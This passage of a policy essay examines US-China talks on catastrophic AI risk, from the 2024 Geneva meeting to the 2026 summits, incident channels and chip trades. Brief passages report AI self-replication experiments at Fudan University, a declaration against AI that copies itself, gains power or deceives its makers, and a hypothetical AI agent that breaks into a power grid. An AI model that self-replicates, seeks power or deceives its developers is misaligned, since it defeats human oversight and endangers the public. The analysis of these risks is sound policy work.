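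These precautions have drawbacks, which Guest and Williams accept. The most worrying evidence may come from systems that nobody outside the company has seen. Evidence that the listener's own scientists can reproduce may also teach them something dangerous, as the virologist's sample could. As a partial solution, both sides could test a model that anyone can download and compare results without describing their own unreleased systems, though they would learn nothing about the most advanced systems.

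The paper's advice is based on reasoning about how leaks might happen, not on a count of leaks at past dialogues. It also doesn't cover espionage against participants, such as the theft of a delegate's laptop, which organisers cannot prevent by limiting discussion to published papers.

### Are Chinese leaders already trying to build human-level AI?

A warning about the power of AI can do more harm if Chinese leaders don't already believe AI is that powerful. The public evidence on whether they do is mixed, and most of it concerns what the government wanted up to 2025.

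In May 2017 AlphaGo, a program from the Google company DeepMind, beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie at the board game Go. Two months later the Chinese government published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. People sometimes call AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. As with Hiroshima, a public demonstration may have had more effect than any private conversation could have. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to both the development and the risks of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean either AI as capable as a person or merely AI with many uses, so we can't tell from it which the leaders meant.

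Later policy put more emphasis on using AI than on reaching human level. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 called for adoption of AI devices and agents among people and businesses to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek's founder has named human-level AI as the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive said in September 2025 that his company was aiming for superintelligence. State support for such companies does not mean that the state shares their goals.

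On balance, these documents suggest that the Chinese government wants to lead in AI and spread it through the economy, but has not publicly declared a crash programme to build human-level systems. They are weak evidence about whether it has a secret one, since Stalin's decrees on uranium were secret too. Chinese leaders may also have changed their priorities since 2025. Xi's mention of "loss of control" in 2026 shows that he takes some of the dangers seriously, but it does not show what he intends to build.

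A foreigner who tells Chinese leaders how powerful human-level AI could be might persuade them to start racing towards it if they mainly want AI to improve their factories, but would add little if they are already racing. Musk's warning that a superintelligence could displace the Communist Party carried this risk, because a listener could conclude that the Party should build one first. A visitor can reduce the risk by concentrating on evidence that developers may be unable to control such a system, and by saying as little as possible about how it would benefit a government that could control it.

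## American and Chinese talks on catastrophic AI risk

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss the dangers of AI in May 2024, then did not meet on the subject again for more than two years. The talks resumed in 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at three summits. Both governments have published the dates of these meetings but very little of what was said.

### Geneva, May 2024

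Joe Biden and Xi agreed to official talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. The following January, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, met Wang Yi, the senior Chinese foreign-policy official, over two days in Bangkok, and they agreed to hold the first session in the spring. World Journal's *落實元首共識 中國外交部：將與美展開AI議題政府對話* dates the formal agreement to a meeting of the two foreign ministers on 26 April, less than three weeks before the talks.

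The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May. Each included people from several agencies, but their leaders had very different jobs. Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center, who led the Americans, worked on technology at the National Security Council and the State Department. Yang Tao, who led the Chinese, ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. Afterwards the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their industry. Ryan Hass called the meeting "shambolic", which seems fair.

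Opinions differ on whether Geneva achieved anything. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, credits it with the statement on human control of nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi made that November. But Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the Geneva talks were not believed to have touched on nuclear decisions. If so, other conversations probably contributed more to the statement. The two governments did not arrange a second session. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea in 2025, they named AI as a promising area for cooperation, according to World Journal, but nothing followed until the next spring.

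### From Beijing to New York

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Global Times' *Chinese, US leaders agree to launch intergovernmental AI dialogue* reported that on 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the two leaders had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Guo gave no agenda, but the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. This was an easy place to start because neither government had to admit anything about its own models or accept limits on them.

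Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they began after about eighteen. On 20 September, during trade negotiations in Manhattan, he proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. Stanciuc (2026) reported the next day in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that chip export controls had not been on the agenda and that Beijing had not yet answered.

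On 24 September the Chinese commerce ministry announced that the first AI dialogue had taken place within the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Four days later the ministry said that the two sides had exchanged views on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* adds that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who already led the trade talks, would also lead the AI dialogue, and that the next session would take place by the end of November. However, Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that the Trump administration described the November session as the inaugural one, which suggests that the September exchange was fairly brief.

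Putting AI under the trade negotiators has advantages. Bessent and He meet often and can speak to their presidents directly, and Xi has known He since they worked together in Xiamen in the 1980s. But neither negotiator is an expert on AI, so the quality of the talks depends heavily on whom they bring. The arrangement also ties AI to the trade relationship, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

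In a September 2026 survey of the talks' prospects for ChinaTalk, former American diplomat Jay Kimmel lists several dialogues that ended because of unrelated disputes. After Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, for example, China cut off military channels and suspended talks on law enforcement and climate change.

### The incident channel

Bessent wants each country to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. Two months after the agreement, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

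Such a channel could keep one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua scholar who takes part in the dialogue with Brookings, warned before the May summit that a malfunctioning AI system could lead to this mistake, and she proposed setting up ways to communicate about incidents.

Suppose that an AI agent from Arvia breaks into Belmar's power grid, and Belmar's president thinks it is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. He believes that Arvia would use the channel to send an alert 80 per cent of the time after an accident, and 20 per cent of the time after an attack, to disguise it. An alert should then lower his estimate of the chance of an attack from 50 to 20 per cent, while silence should raise it to 80 per cent. Before the channel existed, silence would have left his estimate at 50 per cent. The channel could therefore make matters worse if an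 Arvian company hides an accident from its own government, or takes a week to notice that its agent was responsible.

Experience with military hotlines is discouraging. During the dispute over a Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to call his counterpart on a crisis hotline, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Kimmel thinks the same could happen with an AI hotline. Raising an alert about AI may be even harder, because the government whose model has misbehaved has to make the call.

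The two militaries have been talking more. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) describes a two-day meeting on crisis communication in Washington in early November and talks on maritime safety in Shanghai later that month. It also reports that a memorandum on preventing accidents is progressing slowly, partly because American officials disagree with one another. These contacts could help if an AI incident involved military equipment, but neither government has said publicly how the contacts would connect to the new channel.

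### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him giving two versions of the agreement. In the first, humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the second, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles would break the first rule but probably not the second.

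Both versions are also weaker than they may sound. An officer who approves a hundred computer-generated targets in an hour is involved, though he may not be exercising much judgement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

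The Chinese account is more general than Bessent's. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls for coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. He may have accepted Bessent's wording in private and preferred not to publish it, or Bessent may have turned a broad remark about human control into a military commitment. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons covered much less but was better documented, because both governments published it.

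Trump's own comments were inconsistent. In Shenzhen he told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. He told journalists that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", then added that "whoever wins SI wins", according to *Bessent*, an Epoch Times report (Frudd, 2026). Xi could reasonably have left the meeting unsure what rules Trump would accept.

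### The November round and the summit with Russia

Bessent announced on 10 November that preparations for the next round of the dialogue were under way. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported on 21 November that the two governments had confirmed it for the 27th, but that their teams were still discussing the agenda and participants. By early December neither government appeared to have announced that the session took place, and no list of participants was public. The officials may have met without announcing it or postponed the meeting to the next summit, which both sides expected in Miami in December.

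Trump and Xi also met the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, in Shenzhen on 19 November. The joint text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points, on reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, the legal immunity of state officials and nuclear risks, none of which mentions AI. Trump said it was good to have guardrails for AI, but according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), he was describing what he and Xi had agreed.

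This looks like a missed opportunity. In May, Xiao's colleague Sun Chenghao had proposed extending the 2024 promise of human control over nuclear weapons to other nuclear powers, including Russia. The three presidents repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised to talk about reducing nuclear risks, so adding the promise of human control would have taken only one more sentence. Xi also asked at the summit for ways to communicate in a crisis, but the account in Global Times (2026) does not connect this request with AI.

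### The unofficial talks

Scientists kept talking during the two years when officials did not. The best-known unofficial meetings are the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Andrew Yao, who had already warned of existential risks from AI, organised them with Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Participants talk in private and then publish a statement under their own names.

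| Meeting | What the signatories asked for |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Governments should register the most capable models, and developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, unduly increase its own power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers about any of these |
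| Venice, September 2024 | Governments should prepare for emergencies together, require proof of safety and pay for independent research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Developers should show that their systems are safe before release, and governments should agree on limits that others can check |

The Beijing list is the most useful of these for a private warning, because it names specific behaviour that scientists in either country can test for. In December 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two openly available models, one American and one Chinese, had copied themselves in many trials when told to. The models had tools and instructions that made this easier, so the experiment did not show that they would try it unprompted. But a Chinese official could learn about one of the dangers on the list from Chinese scientists whose tests included a Chinese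 model.

The signatories of the Beijing statement include Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, and Xue Lan, who chairs a Chinese government committee of experts on AI governance. Xi wrote a friendly letter to Yao in June 2024, which suggests that Yao's opinion carries some weight. The statements are weaker evidence that the talks persuaded anyone, however, because the organisers mostly invite people who already take these dangers seriously, and the Chinese and American participants may well have agreed before they met.

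Kimmel cites Concordia AI's count of twelve unofficial dialogues on AI between China and Western countries. He asked thirteen people to rate twelve possible subjects for official talks. Seven were former American officials who had negotiated with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and the other six took part in unofficial talks or worked on AI safety. They scored each subject from 1 to 5 for importance and for the chance of meaningful progress.

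Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but they disagreed about what was feasible. The former officials gave only two subjects a better than even chance: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to find and repair weaknesses in widely shared software. The other group was more optimistic about almost everything. When Kimmel combined importance with feasibility, the top subjects mostly concerned misuse, particularly the use of AI to make biological or other unconventional weapons.

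Thirteen people from one man's professional contacts are a very small sample, and the former officials were all American. Still, the former officials' pessimism is informative because they have seen what happens to good ideas in official negotiations. People in unofficial talks meet the Chinese experts who are most interested in AI safety, so they may overestimate how receptive Chinese officials will be.

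### What each side wants to discuss

The two agendas overlap more than the Geneva meeting suggested.

| Subject | American officials | Chinese officials and experts |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by criminals and terrorists | Bessent's main concern in May | Xiao names cyberattacks and biological weapons |
| Loss of control | Bessent added agents that nobody can control in September | Xi and several scholars raise it themselves |
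| Testing models before release | Bessent wants to exchange methods | Experts will exchange methods but refuse to adopt American rules |
| Military use | Human involvement in major operations | Sun wants agreed limits on AI in nuclear command systems |
| Chips | Discuss them elsewhere | They oppose the controls, though some would also discuss them elsewhere |
| Global rules | Trump opposes them | They want the United Nations to have a central role |

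American officials have also become more willing to discuss the most advanced models. In May Bessent talked about keeping these models from outsiders. By November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to compare ways of testing models before release and of keeping "human judgment firmly in command". He also said neither side should have illusions about their differences.

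The Chinese care a lot about equal standing. Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University, is open to exchanging incident reports and testing methods with the Americans but objects to China "being folded passively into" rules that the United States wrote alone. She also worries that security could become an excuse for restricting civilian AI, open models and scientific exchange. VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026) reports that Wang Yi made a similar complaint to American visitors in Beijing on 13 November, asking for more dialogue on AI but opposing the tendency to treat everything as a security question.

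Chinese officials seldom tell foreigners that they worry about the stability of their own political system, but their domestic rules on chatbots reflect that worry. As a result, the two sides can mean different things by words such as "safety" and "controllable". An American team that came to compare tests for deception could meet a Chinese team that had prepared to discuss political answers that chatbots are forbidden to give, and each team would believe its topic was safety.

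### What Chinese leaders have said about the danger

Xi has talked about AI risk to domestic audiences as well as foreign ones, which makes his concern somewhat easier to believe. In April 2025 he told a Politburo study session that AI brought unprecedented risks and called for early warning and emergency response systems. That September a standards committee under the internet regulator published a revised safety framework that covered the risk of AI escaping human control. Chinese officials took up this subject during the long gap in official talks, so American negotiators probably did not prompt them to do so.

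Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, has been more explicit than serving officials. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, she urged countries to cooperate on catastrophic risks from AI, according to Concordia AI's newsletter. Her government could disown the remark because she no longer holds office, but a former official of her standing probably would not have made it if she expected Beijing to object.

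A less familiar piece of evidence comes from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, the Ministry of State Security's research institute. In an essay published just before the May summit, the institute warned that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises, and argued that only China and the United States could lead the world towards effective rules. People who write for a security ministry have little reason to flatter foreign scientists, though an essay timed for a summit may also have been meant to please the visitors.

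None of this means that Chinese leaders want to slow down. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said that the industry needed to pace its most advanced work. Asked about the American dialogue at the end of that month, Guo called it an "important pathway" for AI that benefits everyone and repeated that the United Nations should have the central role. He did not mention a slower pace in the remarks reported by Yeni Şafak. That summer, a Chinese state media article cited by Kimmel had already accused the United States of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. An appeal to slow down from companies that are ahead would naturally strengthen that suspicion. Xi's public position is that people should control AI, which is compatible with building it as fast as possible.

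### Trading chips for safety

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. Because China wants these chips, the United States could in principle relax the controls in return for safety commitments.

The argument for giving China more chips in exchange for a promise to limit advanced AI is that the promise would be a greater sacrifice if it also made the American lead permanent. Soviet leaders, for instance, agreed to talks on missile defence only once they were catching up in missiles. A larger supply of chips could similarly make Chinese leaders less afraid that safety rules would leave them permanently weaker. Washington could also withhold later shipments if China broke its word.

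Opponents, most forcefully McGuire, argue that the Chinese government would take the chips and keep its promise only as long as it was convenient. Nobody can recall a chip after delivery. The extra computing power would also help Chinese companies build more capable systems sooner, which seems at odds with the purpose of an agreement about the danger of such systems.

Suppose, with invented figures, that Arvia would lose an advantage worth 10 by selling Belmar the chips and gain 30 if Belmar kept its safety promise. Arvia comes out 20 ahead if Belmar keeps the promise and 10 behind if it cheats, so the sale makes sense only if Belmar is more than one-third likely to be honest. If Arvia delivers the chips in four equal batches and would discover any cheating after the first, it risks only 2.5, and about an 11 per cent chance of honesty is enough. But this works only if Arvia can detect cheating,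 and there is no established way to check from abroad whether a company has trained a dangerous model.

Renting computing power to China would give Washington more leverage than selling it hardware, because the owner of a data centre can cut off a customer the same day. But on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in data centres abroad. Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s, the best American chip they can buy under licence, because China was trying to build its own. If he is right, permission to buy more H200s would matter little to Beijing, and only the chips that Washington least wants to sell would tempt it.

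Neither government is attempting this trade now. Sun thought leaving chip exports to other meetings would improve the atmosphere, and Kimmel also wants chip exports discussed in economic channels. The separation is somewhat artificial, since Bessent and He lead both sets of talks, but it has held so far. China's foreign and commerce ministries protested the November restrictions, but Xi still discussed AI safety with Trump that week.

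Keeping chips out of the discussion seems right when the Americans are warning China about accidents, since China has its own reasons to heed those warnings. If the Americans later ask China to limit how capable its AI systems become, they will find it much harder to avoid discussing chips.

### The record against the seven premises

The first premise, that a channel reaches the leader, is easily satisfied. Xi met Trump three times between May and November, and He Lifeng can brief Xi between summits. Whether any American has used these opportunities to give Xi a serious warning is much less clear. Trump told Fox News after Shenzhen that he "spoke to President Xi about" AI, but that remark doesn't show how long or how seriously they discussed it. Musk's account of his own warning has no independent confirmation, and nobody has published what Kissinger told Xi about AI. In the public record,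 Xi is usually the one who brings up human control.

American officials have made the second premise, credibility, harder to satisfy. In the interview where he described the agreement on military AI, Bessent also called Chinese models "dangerous" and said the United States "must stay ahead". The American president calls AI "almost completely good" and says he would accept "reasonable" regulations, but not if they destroyed trillions of dollars of value. A Chinese adviser could fairly ask why his government should fear something the Americans are so eager to build. The more convincing evidence comes from American companies that have admitted embarrassing failures of their own systems.

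The third premise has stronger support because senior Chinese scientists have confirmed much of the danger, but their confirmation is only partly independent. The essay from the security ministry's institute relied on the *International AI Safety Report* and used Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, as its example. If Xi's advisers mostly repeat foreign findings, he is hearing the same warning twice, and experiments such as Fudan's should count for more.

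Losing face is a smaller obstacle for Xi than it was for many leaders in the earlier cases. He has already called publicly for human control of AI, so stricter rules would look consistent with his position. They would be harder to announce just after an American demand or new chip restrictions. Trump may have more face to lose, since he has repeatedly promised not to hold the technology back.

Progress on the fifth premise, the move from talk to policy, has been modest. The governments have created a dialogue, promised an incident channel and reached an unwritten understanding. In May, four months before their government agreed to an incident channel, Xiao and Cai both recommended ways to report incidents. But Bessent made the official proposal, and hotlines are so familiar that he hardly needed their recommendations. Stronger evidence that the talks shaped policy would be an unusual detail,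 such as a Chinese rule that adopted the Beijing statement's wording on AI systems that copy themselves.

The sixth premise, that the other side does not conceal or exploit, is largely untested because neither country has given the other access that would reveal cheating. In 2015 Xi and Obama agreed that their governments would not steal commercial secrets by hacking. Kimmel calls that promise short-lived and unenforceable, partly because it depended on proving intent. The Shenzhen understanding has the same weakness, because a foreign observer cannot tell whether an officer or a program chose a target. Most commanders want to control their own weapons, which gives both countries some reason to comply anyway. But that reason weakens if automatic weapons win battles, and the Pentagon is already planning a command for autonomous warfare.

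On the seventh premise, there is no public sign that the talks have made either country race harder. The leaders' ordinary rhetoric seems a bigger danger. Trump says at press conferences that whoever wins in AI wins everything, so Chinese officials can learn his view without a confidential briefing. The chip restrictions have also given China a strong reason to develop its own supply of chips, whatever Americans tell Xi about safety.
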